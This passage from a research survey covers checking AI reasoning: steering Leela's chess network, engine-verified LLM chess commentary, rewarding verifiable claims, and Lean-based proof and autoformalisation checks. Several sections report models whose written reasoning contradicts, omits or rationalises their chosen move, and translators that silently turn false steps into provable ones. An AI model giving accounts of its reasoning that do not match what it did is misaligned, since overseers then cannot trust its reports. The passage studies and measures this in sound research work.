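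Sandmann and colleagues checked a narrower version of this objection, that the steering only promotes captures and checks. Among the 31 Stockfish concepts, those that better separate captures and checks from other moves tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, and the concept for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction most.

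Steering at layer 2 supports the idea of a late override more directly. It worked nearly as well as the best late setting, although it made the network fail 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the right move's probability changed through the middle layers almost as it does without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's effect on the solution. The researchers have not identified the components that carry out the override.

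### Checking the training target

Leela's policy network is trained to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles. During self-play, Leela explores a tree of continuations, spending more visits on moves that the policy network rates highly or that lead to positions with a good value. The policy network then learns to predict each move's share of the visits. If the search preferred a quiet move in the forgotten puzzles, the network would be imitating it correctly, and the fault would lie in the training objective.

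Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on every forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. By the measure used in training, layer 13 was closer to the target than the final layer in 77.5% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the objective would have rewarded the solution, so the failures are errors by the standard used to train the network. However, the positions probably never occurred in training, and the final layer's caution may well be a good policy for the positions the network was trained on.

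The search relies on the network's own value output, so it is not an independent reference. The solutions don't depend on the search because they come from Lichess's computer analysis. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49 puzzles where the training search failed to favour it.

The value output also limits what one can say about the network's knowledge. It gives an average winning chance of 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones. After the correct move is played, the figure for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. So neither output reflects the win in the original position, but the value output usually does one move later. Sandmann and colleagues show that the 21.6% figure is consistent with the policy. The average of the network's evaluations after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probability for that move, is 23.0%.

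In actual play, search recovers most of the forgotten solutions. The engine finds the first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after evaluating 8 positions and in 99.1% after 2,048. When it uses the policy read from layer 13 instead, it finds the first move in 75.3% of them after 8 positions.

### A mate in one that gets 28.8%

Lin and colleagues studied a similar failure by examining the network's features. In one position, White's queen can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn. The Leela network they studied, BT4, gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. Another queen capture, on d7, got 26.1%.

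The network represents the facts that make the mate work. A white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Cutting the connection from d3 to h7 in three features that carry this information lowered the mate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention on those features lowered it to 0.7%. A black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. Copying the feature for "defended by the rook" onto h7 lowered the mate's probability to 9.3%.

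The obstacle was a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. The mate's probability rose to 91.7% when the pawn was removed, and to 90.6% when the pawn stayed but the feature that detects it was deleted. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive relationships involving this pawn, which makes the network less sensitive to an immediate win.

The interventions show that the pawn's representation suppresses the mate, but most of the effect remains unexplained. According to the researchers, deleting the pawn feature makes White's queen on h3 seem unprotected, so the network favors moving it. The deletion did reduce the activation of another feature, linked to queen exchanges, by 37%. But suppressing that second feature directly raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, out of a total effect of about 62. A general preference for moving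 the queen should also have made the capture on d7 more likely, yet its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.3%. The other intervention on the proposed chain, which made g7 look exposed to a rook, lowered the probability of the competing pawn capture by about 3 points.

Both studies connect missed wins with defensive considerations, but one case isn't enough to show that the mechanism is the same. Lin and colleagues did not trace the mate's rank from layer to layer, so this position doesn't count as a forgotten puzzle in the sense used above.

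### Similar findings in language models

Language models can also give a wrong answer even when a probe or the logit lens can read the right one from their activations. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count repetitions of a word. Three failed on a list of ten, although probes recovered the count almost perfectly. A component 85–93% of the way through the network wrote a fixed wrong answer, and removing the component changed that answer. In one model the lens showed "12" before this component and "8" after it, so the component replaced one wrong answer with another. The probes may also have read the length of the prompt, which grows with the count, rather than the count itself. *The Shape of Wisdom* cites earlier work in which false examples in the prompt override a correct internal answer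 at a critical layer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which late layers correct errors from the middle ones.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used a control for chance that would also suit chess. They asked models factual questions and counted a correct answer as readable only if it scored higher in the middle layers than other answers to the same kind of question. Across eight models, the logit lens found the correct answer readable in 23–42% of failures. A trained probe found it in 27–31%, but the same probe trained on random labels reported 10–15%. The lens, the probe and a third method agreed on only 10–16% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable answer as something the model believes.

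Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final activations so that the correct answer had as much support as in a typical success. This produced the right first token in 83–92% of all failures, and readable answers were no easier to recover than unreadable ones. Recovering an answer by intervention is therefore poor evidence that the network had already found it. This problem affects the chess steering less because its vector contained no information about the solution, whereas the activation edit was built from the correct answer.

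## Checking language models' written chess reasoning against an engine

Language models can write out reasons for a chess move, and a program can check many of these reasons without access to the model's activations. But engines take positions as input, not sentences, so somebody first has to split the text into separate claims and send each one to the simplest reference that can settle it. For the knight sacrifice on g6, the result might look like this:

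| Claim | Reference that can settle it |
|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on h7 | The board |
| Taking the knight is Black's only legal reply | The rules |
| The rook then gives mate on h4 | The rules |
| No other first move wins | An engine |
| The sacrifice keeps Black under pressure | None |

### From commentary to claims

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, automated this sorting in a method called ACT-Eval. They gave six language models a position and a move, and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. GPT-5.4 then split each explanation into claims and added the moves leading up to each claim, so that it made sense on its own. For example, "White can take the bishop" becomes "after the knight takes on d7 and Black's knight goes to h5, White can take the bishop on g6".

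GPT-5.4 next broke each claim into smaller parts and checked them with more than 15 tools. These tools list legal moves, report which piece stands on a square, show what a piece attacks, play out a line, or get an evaluation from Stockfish 14.1. A claim fails if any part is false. In one example, a claim about a queen move to e4 has three parts: the queen is centralised, it attacks a bishop on b4, and it prepares to enter along the e-file. The first part is true, but the queen does not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

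Without tools of their own, the models got between 10.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 55.5% (the small Qwen3-8B) of the checkable parts wrong. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% wrong, but only 9.2% when it could use the same tools while writing. Tools also helped it recognise bad moves. Stockfish rated 41 of the 265 test moves as mistakes or blunders. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which only about five were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones.

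That improvement is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 understands chess, because Stockfish supplied both the labels and the tools. As Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge, it mainly shows that a model can use an engine's evaluation when it has one.

### Claims that an engine leaves open

ACT-Eval leaves out claims about pressure, initiative or a piece's "most active" square, because no tool can refute them. An engine can score a position as half a pawn better for White, but the score doesn't show whether pressure is the reason. The error rates therefore cover only the checkable part of a commentary, and a model can lower its rate by being vague.

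Other claims can be checked only after someone decides what the words mean. In one test position, Black's queen gives check on h4, and according to the expert annotation, this forces White's king to g1. White could legally block with the bishop instead, but that allows immediate mate. ACT-Eval therefore instructs its judge to call a reply forced if every alternative is at least as bad. The judge still makes mistakes with such words. According to one commentary, after a knight moved to c6, White could not prevent it from going on to b4. The judge found that the move to b4 was still legal after several White replies, which supports the claim, but marked it as false.

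To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers asked four fairly strong amateur players to assess 50 claims. The players agreed with 83–94% of the judge's rejections but only 14–57% of its acceptances, partly because the study counted their verdict "mostly correct" as incorrect. A separate comparison used 29 claims that all four players were confident were false. The judge missed 21% of these with tools and 48% without them. The published error rates are therefore probably too low, although the judge also rejects some valid claims.

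A commentary can also pass verification and still miss the point of the move. In one example, Black's queen gives check on h4, White's king moves to g1, and Black's rook takes the bishop on g2 with another check. This opens the diagonal from Black's queen to White's undefended queen, which Black then wins. One commentary correctly praised the queen check and described several mating threats but never mentioned the rook capture. Its claims were defensible, but it contained neither of the two points in the expert annotation. Access to tools barely changed the share of expert points GPT-5.4 covered, which was 44.6% without tools and 44.0% with them.

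The models in this study explained moves they had not chosen, so even a true explanation could not show how a model had reached a decision.

### Invented moves and pieces

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied a model that does choose its moves, and checked a narrower kind of claim. A second language model listed every move and every piece's stated square in 400 of the first model's reasoning traces, and a chess program checked whether the moves were legal and the squares correct. This method wrongly penalises moves that only become legal later in a line, though the researchers found such cases to be rare.

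The researchers trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model mainly on single best moves, and another mainly on best lines of four to six moves. Both then went through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended only on the final answers, but the share of mentioned moves that were legal still rose, from 48% in both versions to 83% in the best-move version and 88% in the best-line version.

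The best-move version's text became more accurate about the board but less informative about its choice of move. A language model acting as judge judged that this version often ended with a sensible move that its reasoning did not support. Its average score for reasoning quality, which includes agreement with the final move, fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10, while the best-line version's score rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1. Yet the best-move version played somewhat better moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it may have been rationalising a move it had already chosen.

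The researchers call agreement between text and move "faithfulness", but agreement is a weaker property, because the text can agree with the move without having influenced it.

### Rewarding claims that pass the check

If a program can check a model's claims, training can reward the correct ones. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *verifiable process supervision* in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They teach the model to write in a fixed format, so a simple program can find each claim by the phrases around it, without a judge.

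They first generated 10,000 example traces from Stockfish's analyses of Lichess positions. Each trace goes through the engine's top three moves. For each, it states what the move captures, whether it gives check or leads to mate, how play might continue, who is better and by how many pawns, and the chance of winning. It ends by choosing a move. Training the model to imitate these examples teaches it the format. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles then uses the total reward

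R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ

R_form rewards the correct format. R_acc rewards the final move, using a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The sum covers seven subtasks. Subtask k has a reward rₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers set λ to 1.

The subtasks are:

- **Captures and checks** (two subtasks): the claim is right or wrong, and for a capture the trace must also name the piece and the square.
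- **Mate:** a nearly correct number of moves earns part of the reward.
- **Continuation:** the next four moves earn 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for matching Stockfish's line, up to the first mismatch.
- **Advantage in pawns and chance of winning** (two subtasks): the reward shrinks with the distance from Stockfish's number.
- **Consistency:** the final move must be the one to which the trace gives the highest chance of winning.

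For the numerical claims, let d be the distance between the claim and Stockfish's value. The reward is 1 up to a tolerance δ, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a threshold Δ:

rₖ = 1 − (d − δ) / (Δ − δ) for δ < d ≤ Δ

For the chance of winning, δ is 0.1 and Δ is 10 percentage points. If Stockfish gives 71% and the trace gives 75%, the claim scores 1 − 3.9/9.9 ≈ 0.61. The chance of winning is converted from the engine's centipawn score with Lichess's formula, so these two subtasks compare claims with the same engine evaluation in different units.

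The subtasks vary greatly in difficulty, and with equal weights the model could neglect the hard ones. The training therefore keeps a running average μₖ of the reward for each subtask and updates it after every step with the latest batch average r̄ₖ:

μₖ ← (1 − α)μₖ + αr̄ₖ

wₖ ∝ exp((1 − μₖ) / T)

A subtask's weight grows with the room left for improvement, 1 − μₖ, and the constant T controls how strongly. A minimum weight keeps the weights of easy subtasks from falling to zero. The model quickly learned to recognise checks, and the weight of that subtask fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. The weight for predicting the continuation, the hardest subtask, had risen to 0.24 by step 300. Adaptive weights made little difference compared with fixed ones after training on 10,000 example traces. After training on a million, they reduced the average error in the chance of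 winning from about 22 to 19 percentage points.

### What happens without the extra reward

The main comparison is between rewarding only answers and also rewarding claims. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, the results on new puzzles were:

| Training | Best move found | Error in chance of winning | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example traces only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
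| Then rewards for answers alone | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Then rewards for answers and claims | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |

Rewarding only the model's answers more than doubled how often it chose the best move, but made its stated reasoning worse. Rewarding its claims as well gave the same accuracy, and its reasoning ended up better than before training. A second model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern. Its consistency fell from 0.978 to 0.312 when only answers were rewarded, and rose to 0.985 when claims were rewarded too.

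Kim and colleagues take the figure of 0.312 to mean that the model contradicts its own analysis nearly 70% of the time, but in some of these cases it may have left out win rates. The scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points, and the researchers observed that models trained on answers alone often omit them. In two smaller Qwen models, the average error reached 1.0 and consistency fell to almost zero, which almost certainly means that they had stopped stating win rates. These scores do not distinguish a model that leaves out its reasons from one whose reasons contradict its move.

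Omissions may also help explain an apparent conflict with the work on invented moves, where rewarding answers made the text more accurate. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of training reduced the accuracy of claims about captures from 0.399 to 0.215. Dionisopoulos and colleagues measured the share of the model's references that were correct, so the model was not penalized for omissions. Kim and colleagues expected particular claims and counted missing ones as failures.

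Even with rewards for claims, the model's stated chances of winning were off by 22 percentage points on average, including the penalty for omissions. Its predicted continuations agreed with Stockfish's line only slightly more than the example-trained model's did (0.376 versus 0.323). A mismatch is not always an error, since several lines may be equally good.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a much smaller model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. After training on examples alone, the model solved 44.6% of the problems, 63.8% of its arithmetic steps were correct, and its answer matched its written conclusion 82.1% of the time. Rewarding answers alone raised accuracy to 76.0% and correct steps slightly to 65.8%, but reduced agreement with the conclusion to 62.1%. Rewarding the steps and the agreement as well gave 76.3% accuracy, 90.5% correct steps and 88.9%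 agreement. The program verifies the arithmetic exactly but does not check whether a calculation was the right one for the problem, so a model that correctly multiplies two numbers it should have added still passes that step.

### Correct moves without written reasons

A model's success at puzzles is weak evidence that its written reasoning produced the moves. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, on about 13 million positions paired with their best moves, without any written explanations. On 300 mating puzzles, it found the right move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger trained on games and chess writing. KinGPT also beat C1-4B, a language model trained to explain its solutions, on 20 types of puzzle. A model can therefore reach C1-4B's level on these puzzles without producing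 explanations, though the results do not show that C1-4B's explanations have no effect on its moves.

When an engine checks a model's answers as it gives them, it also checks only the moves, not the reasons for them. Tang let a general language model try up to ten times per position, using the rules of chess to reject illegal moves and Stockfish to reject bad ones. With this feedback, the model found the right move in 21.2% of positions, up from 2.0% with ten attempts and no feedback.

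### Recovering the move from its explanation

An explanation that reflects a model's choice should at least help a reader identify that choice. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained the move. Parfenova masked the move names in each explanation, then gave it and the position to a reader model that had to guess the move.

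The reader recovered GPT-4.1-mini's chosen move in 38–40% of cases and the correct move in 6–9%. The second figure is low largely because GPT-4.1-mini found the solution only 7–10% of the time, and about half of its moves were illegal or unreadable. A faithful explanation of a wrong move should point to that move, so it need not reveal the solution.

The first figure has a more serious problem, which is that the reader was also GPT-4.1-mini. Shown the same position, it might pick the same move again whatever the explanation says. With other readers, recovery of the chosen move fell to 7–8% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6–10% (Qwen3-32B). Parfenova ran further controls with these two readers on 50 of the puzzles. The table gives the share of chosen moves they recovered:

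| What the reader received | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Masked explanations helped so little that the difference from the position alone could be chance. The unmasked ones mostly revealed the answer by naming the move. GPT-4.1-mini had no position-only control, so we can't tell how much of its 38–40% came from the text. The controls also understate what the two readers could infer, because responses that named no move counted as wrong guesses, and Llama named a move in only about half of the position-only cases.

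Even a high recovery rate would not show that an explanation is faithful, because a justification written after the choice can also point clearly to the move. And a faithful explanation might be too difficult for a weak reader to use. The test measures whether the text contains information about the choice, and here it detected little beyond the move's name.

Chess vocabulary can make an explanation look better than it is. In pawn endings, the GPT-4.1-mini reader recovered the chosen move from 55% of explanations that mentioned an expected theme, such as promotion, and from 26% of those that didn't. The chosen move was about as likely to be correct when the explanation mentioned a theme (14%) as when it didn't (11%).

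Text can influence a model's choice of move without containing a good reason for it. When Parfenova asked another model to rank all legal moves, adding a short explanation from a different puzzle reduced how often the model put the correct move in its top three, from 42% to 26%.

### More informative or only more like the engine

Kim and colleagues measured how much the written reasoning influences the model's final move. They reordered the win rates stated in finished traces and checked whether the final move changed. It changed in 93.6% of positions after training with rewards for claims, but in only 41.5% after training on answers alone. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the final move changed in 83.6% and 57.8% of positions, respectively.

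This is good evidence that the rewards made the final move depend more on the text. A reader who sees the stated win rates can therefore predict the model's move with more confidence. Part of the difference is because the model trained on answers alone often gave several moves almost the same win rate, or no win rate at all, which left little in the text for the final move to depend on.

The experiment does not show whether the model compared the moves in order to choose one, or settled on a move early and then gave it the highest win rate. In both cases the final move would follow the win rates, and changing them would change the move. The training reward cannot separate these cases either. Six of the seven subtasks compare the trace with the position or with Stockfish, and only consistency compares it with the model's own choice. If the model's internal evaluation of a position differs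 from Stockfish's, the reward favours writing down Stockfish's.

The model trained on claims may not choose its moves by comparing win rates. If it did, more accurate win rates should lead to better moves. The average win-rate error fell by about half, from 0.452 to 0.218, but the share of best moves hardly changed, from 0.534 to 0.536. The model trained on answers alone evidently had another way of finding good moves, and the model trained on claims may still use it. This is not conclusive, because the two models could have reached the same accuracy in different ways.

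The arithmetic experiments suggest that rewarding correct claims can make a model's answer match its text more often, even without a separate reward for consistency. When the researchers rewarded only the answer and the arithmetic steps, the answer matched the written conclusion 81.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% when they rewarded the answer alone. However, these figures don't show how the model reached the written conclusion.

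A more direct test would use the stated reason to predict what the model does in other positions. If a trace rejects a move because a bishop guards a square, the experimenter can remove the bishop and see whether the model now plays the move. The experimenter also needs to measure how often the model changes its move after unrelated changes to the position. When Parfenova shifted a king or pawn in 25 puzzles, a small language model changed its move in 96% of the altered positions. If a model is that unstable, a changed move after the bishop is removed would be almost no evidence that the bishop mattered.

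### A model that plays and explains

Weak play is less of an obstacle in QUEEN, which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) present in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. QUEEN connects a Leela network to a 3-billion-parameter language model through added layers that give the language model access to Leela's activations while it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these layers on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces would stand on a given rank after a series of moves. They then trained QUEEN on 15,000 explanations written by a stronger language model, after discarding those with illegal moves or mistakes.

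QUEEN next learned from its own analysis. It proposed three moves in a position, explained the position after each one, and combined the results into an explanation of why one move was best. Further training taught it to write that explanation directly. Seven rounds of this raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 in the same comparison, and the median grandmaster is rated about 2730 in fast games on Lichess.

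Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations by accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They use playing strength as a proxy for accuracy, tactical puzzles to test whether QUEEN can back up its recommendations, and language models to assess the prose. These criteria can show that the advice is good and readable, but none of them tests whether an explanation matches the computation behind the move. During training, an earlier version of the model produced the reasons by actually comparing alternatives. The final version may have learned to make that comparison internally, or it may only have learned to write similar text. In one published example, the best move appears first in the text, followed by the opponent's reply and the follow-up, so writing out that line cannot have helped the model choose the move.

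Researchers could investigate this in QUEEN, because the methods that revealed look-ahead in Leela should also work on the Leela network inside it. They could disturb the activations on the square where the third move of the stated line lands. If the explanation relies on the same information as the choice of move, both should change. If the move changes but QUEEN still gives the old line as its justification, that would be evidence against the explanation.

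## Checking mathematical and logical reasoning with proof assistants and solvers

A program can check a mathematical proof that it could never have found, so it doesn't need to be as good at finding proofs as the model it judges. In chess, the reference has to be roughly as strong as the model, because there is usually no quick way to confirm that a move is the best one.

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the prover could try ten different things at each one. There are 10^20 possible sequences, but a checker only has to examine the 20 steps the prover chose. Good provers don't search blindly, so the real gap is smaller, but still very large. Checking can be even simpler in cryptography. According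 to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can test an AI-found attack on the signature scheme HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys.

Most of the work below uses the proof assistant Lean. People and models usually write a Lean proof as a series of commands, called *tactics*, that change the current assumptions and what remains to be proved. Lean uses the tactics to build a complete formal proof, which its kernel then checks. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a more capable prover does not require a more capable checker.

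The command *sorry* makes Lean provisionally accept a statement without a proof, and an author can declare any statement an *axiom*, which the kernel then treats as true. Anyone checking a proof must therefore also confirm that it contains no *sorry* and no unexpected axioms.

### Computer-checked proofs by AI models

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had put all of it into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude did this in 11 days, working largely on its own. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that the proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could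 check by reading. But a reader who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, only needs to read the theorem's statement, which involves only whole numbers and powers.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do substantially better. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing down their entries. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), outside checkers rebuilt the Lean proof and ran its 95,910 declarations through two kernels, one written in C++ and one in Rust. An error that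 one kernel missed because of a bug would therefore get through only if the other kernel missed it too.

The same paper shows that such a certificate confirms a theorem but doesn't explain why it matters or what else follows from it. While working towards its main result, the model proved that a certain kind of network needs a faster-than-linear number of parts to decide whether all the entries in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two outside mathematicians realised that this gave the first such bound for ordinary logic circuits, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI's Lean code, which the kernel had checked, covered the networks but not the circuits. Go Check Yourself later formalised the connection between them.

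Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this can be much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages for ten earlier results by an OpenAI model. But formal statements can rest on specialised definitions, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that checking them often takes human experts.

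A checked proof also does not show how the model found it. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model formalised each argument in Lean only after finding it. The Lean version is therefore evidence about the theorem, and perhaps about the written argument, but not about the search that produced them. OpenAI also released a model's narration of its thinking for each result, but the Lean kernel does not check these narrations.

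In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading the reasoning document for a proof that starts from Yuen's earlier work. Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because a Lean version exists, but calls the document "interesting but opaque". It states the problem and then goes straight to the key idea without showing where the idea came from. Understanding why a proof works is also separate from checking that it is correct. OpenAI's faster matrix multiplication method was already public in October, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an account of it for other mathematicians in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

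### Checking one step at a time

A proof assistant can also check reasoning that a language model writes in English, once it is translated into a formal language. *Autoformalisation* automates this translation. The usual procedure is to isolate one step, write its assumptions and conclusion in Lean, and have a prover try to prove the resulting statement or its negation.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give the example of three real numbers, where a is greater than b and b is greater than c. It follows that a is greater than c:

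a, b, c : ℝ, a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c

The sign ⊢ separates the assumptions from the conclusion. If a model had concluded c > a instead, the prover could refute the step by finding numbers that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion, such as a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the step remains undecided, since it may be true but too hard to prove.

Both verdicts apply to the translation, which may differ from the original step. Cornish and colleagues call it *error induction* when a valid step becomes a false formal statement, and *silent correction* when an invalid step becomes a true one. Silent correction is more dangerous for someone looking for mistakes, because the kernel accepts the corrected statement and the mistake in the original step goes undetected.

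Translating a claim into Lean can easily make a false claim provable or a true claim false, as subtraction shows. Every variable in Lean has a type, and for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for integers, where 3 − 5 is −2, but Lean can prove it if the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers. The same choice makes the claim that (a − b) + b always equals a false, although it is true for integers, because (3 − 5) + 5 then equals 5 rather than 3.

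Cornish and colleagues found a similar case in practice. A correct step assumed that 3^x = 5 and contained the number 45, which they changed to 51 to make the step false. The translation model Kimina had declared x as a real number in the correct step, but it declared x as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step's assumptions were contradictory. Lean could therefore prove the false step, because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

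### How often translations hide errors

To measure how often this happens, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from 1,179 solutions that human experts had found free of errors. They had GPT-5.2 change each step slightly so that it became false. A panel of three language models judged that 97.8% of the changes had worked. If a translator is faithful, a prover should never be able to refute the original steps or prove the altered ones. The researchers combine the failures into one figure:

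unfaithful share = ½ × (originals refuted) + ½ × (altered steps proved) + (steps without a valid translation)

Each share is a percentage of all steps of that kind, including those without a valid translation. Suppose half the steps are original and half are altered. If the prover refutes 4% of the original steps and proves 30% of the altered ones, and 10% of all steps get no valid translation, the unfaithful share is 2 + 15 + 10 = 27%. This is a lower bound, because it leaves out steps that the prover can't decide and translations that get the right verdict but mean something else. For example, a translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would get a perfect score.

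Cornish and colleagues tested four fairly small models trained for autoformalisation and four large general-purpose models. All four specialised models often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel scored best of the four on the combined measure, but it also silently corrected the most errors. The researchers suspect this is because it was trained to produce Lean statements that have proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Goedel on every set of problems, mainly because they corrected fewer errors. They are also much larger, so the lack of specialised training may not be the only reason.

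When a simple program, rather than GPT-5.2, altered the steps, the share of altered steps that Goedel made provable rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder sets. The researchers think that cruder errors are easier for the model to detect and repair. Some of the increase may instead come from steps that the program left true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

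### Why a proof of the conclusion is not enough

Even with a perfect translation, a prover can confirm a model's conclusion without checking the steps that led to it. Suppose a model's argument is that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 8, and every number divisible by 8 is even, so every number divisible by 4 is even. The first step is false, because 4 is not divisible by 8, but the conclusion is true and a prover can derive it directly from the assumption that a number is divisible by 4. In general, proving that a implies c does not validate an argument that goes from a to b and from b to c, and a stronger prover can more easily fill gaps that the original argument left open.

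*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks each written step into smaller transitions and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one. If a proof considers odd and even values of m separately, for instance, one check is whether these two cases cover every possibility. A language model estimates how suspicious each transition looks, and the system then examines the earliest suspicious one and a few before it.

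Before Lean's verdict on a transition counts, the formal statement has to pass a test of meaning. The system scores how well the statement preserves the premises and the conclusion, along with an overall score for matters such as the direction of an implication, all between 0 and 1. It combines them as

S = √(S_premises × S_conclusion) × S_overall

If the translation keeps the conclusion but only half of the premises, and its overall score is 0.9, the final score is √0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64. When the final score is too low, the system revises the statement and tries again. If the revision also fails, the verdict is inconclusive.

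Wang and colleagues tested this on proofs that GPT-4o had written and experts had marked. The task was to recognise a correct proof or name the first wrong step. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the full system was right on 84.5% of 200 university-level problems, compared with 75.0% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. The table shows the results for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory:

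| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small transitions, no formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system with a looser test of meaning | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full system without small transitions | 60.9% | 62.3% |

Formal checks helped only with a strict test of whether the formal translation kept each step's meaning. With a looser test, both models did slightly worse than with no formal checks. A Lean proof of a mistranslated step can mislead a judge that would otherwise have noticed the error. For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from breaking up the steps, and the formal checks added less than three percentage points.

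In this system, language models divide up the proof, choose which transitions to examine and weigh the evidence, so the kernel does not certify the final answers. The system still missed the error, located it in the wrong place or rejected a correct proof on almost one in five olympiad problems.

### When two different answers both pass

Some bad translations can be detected without judging their meaning. If a problem has exactly one answer, a faithful formal statement should be provable for only one value. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect errors.

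In one example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The Lean translation required only that the answer divide 12 and left out the 4 candies per child, so Lean accepted a proof for the wrong answer, 6, as well as one for 3.

Lin and colleagues trained provers to consider several candidate answers at once and rewarded them for proofs that worked for more than one. They applied the provers to competition problems that three specialised models had translated into formal statements. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, so about 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were demonstrably wrong. The method flagged 1.8% of the problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general-purpose model.

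After adding statements flagged in further experiments, the researchers asked two language models to assess all 225. Both rated 187 unfaithful and 17 faithful, but reversed their ratings of those 17 when told that two answers had passed. That reversal is weak evidence because the question was leading. The main argument against the 17 statements is logical, since a faithful translation of a problem with one answer can't be true of two.

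Finding no second answer is much weaker evidence. One may exist that the prover did not find, or the mistranslated problem may also happen to have only one answer.

### Logic problems and invented axioms

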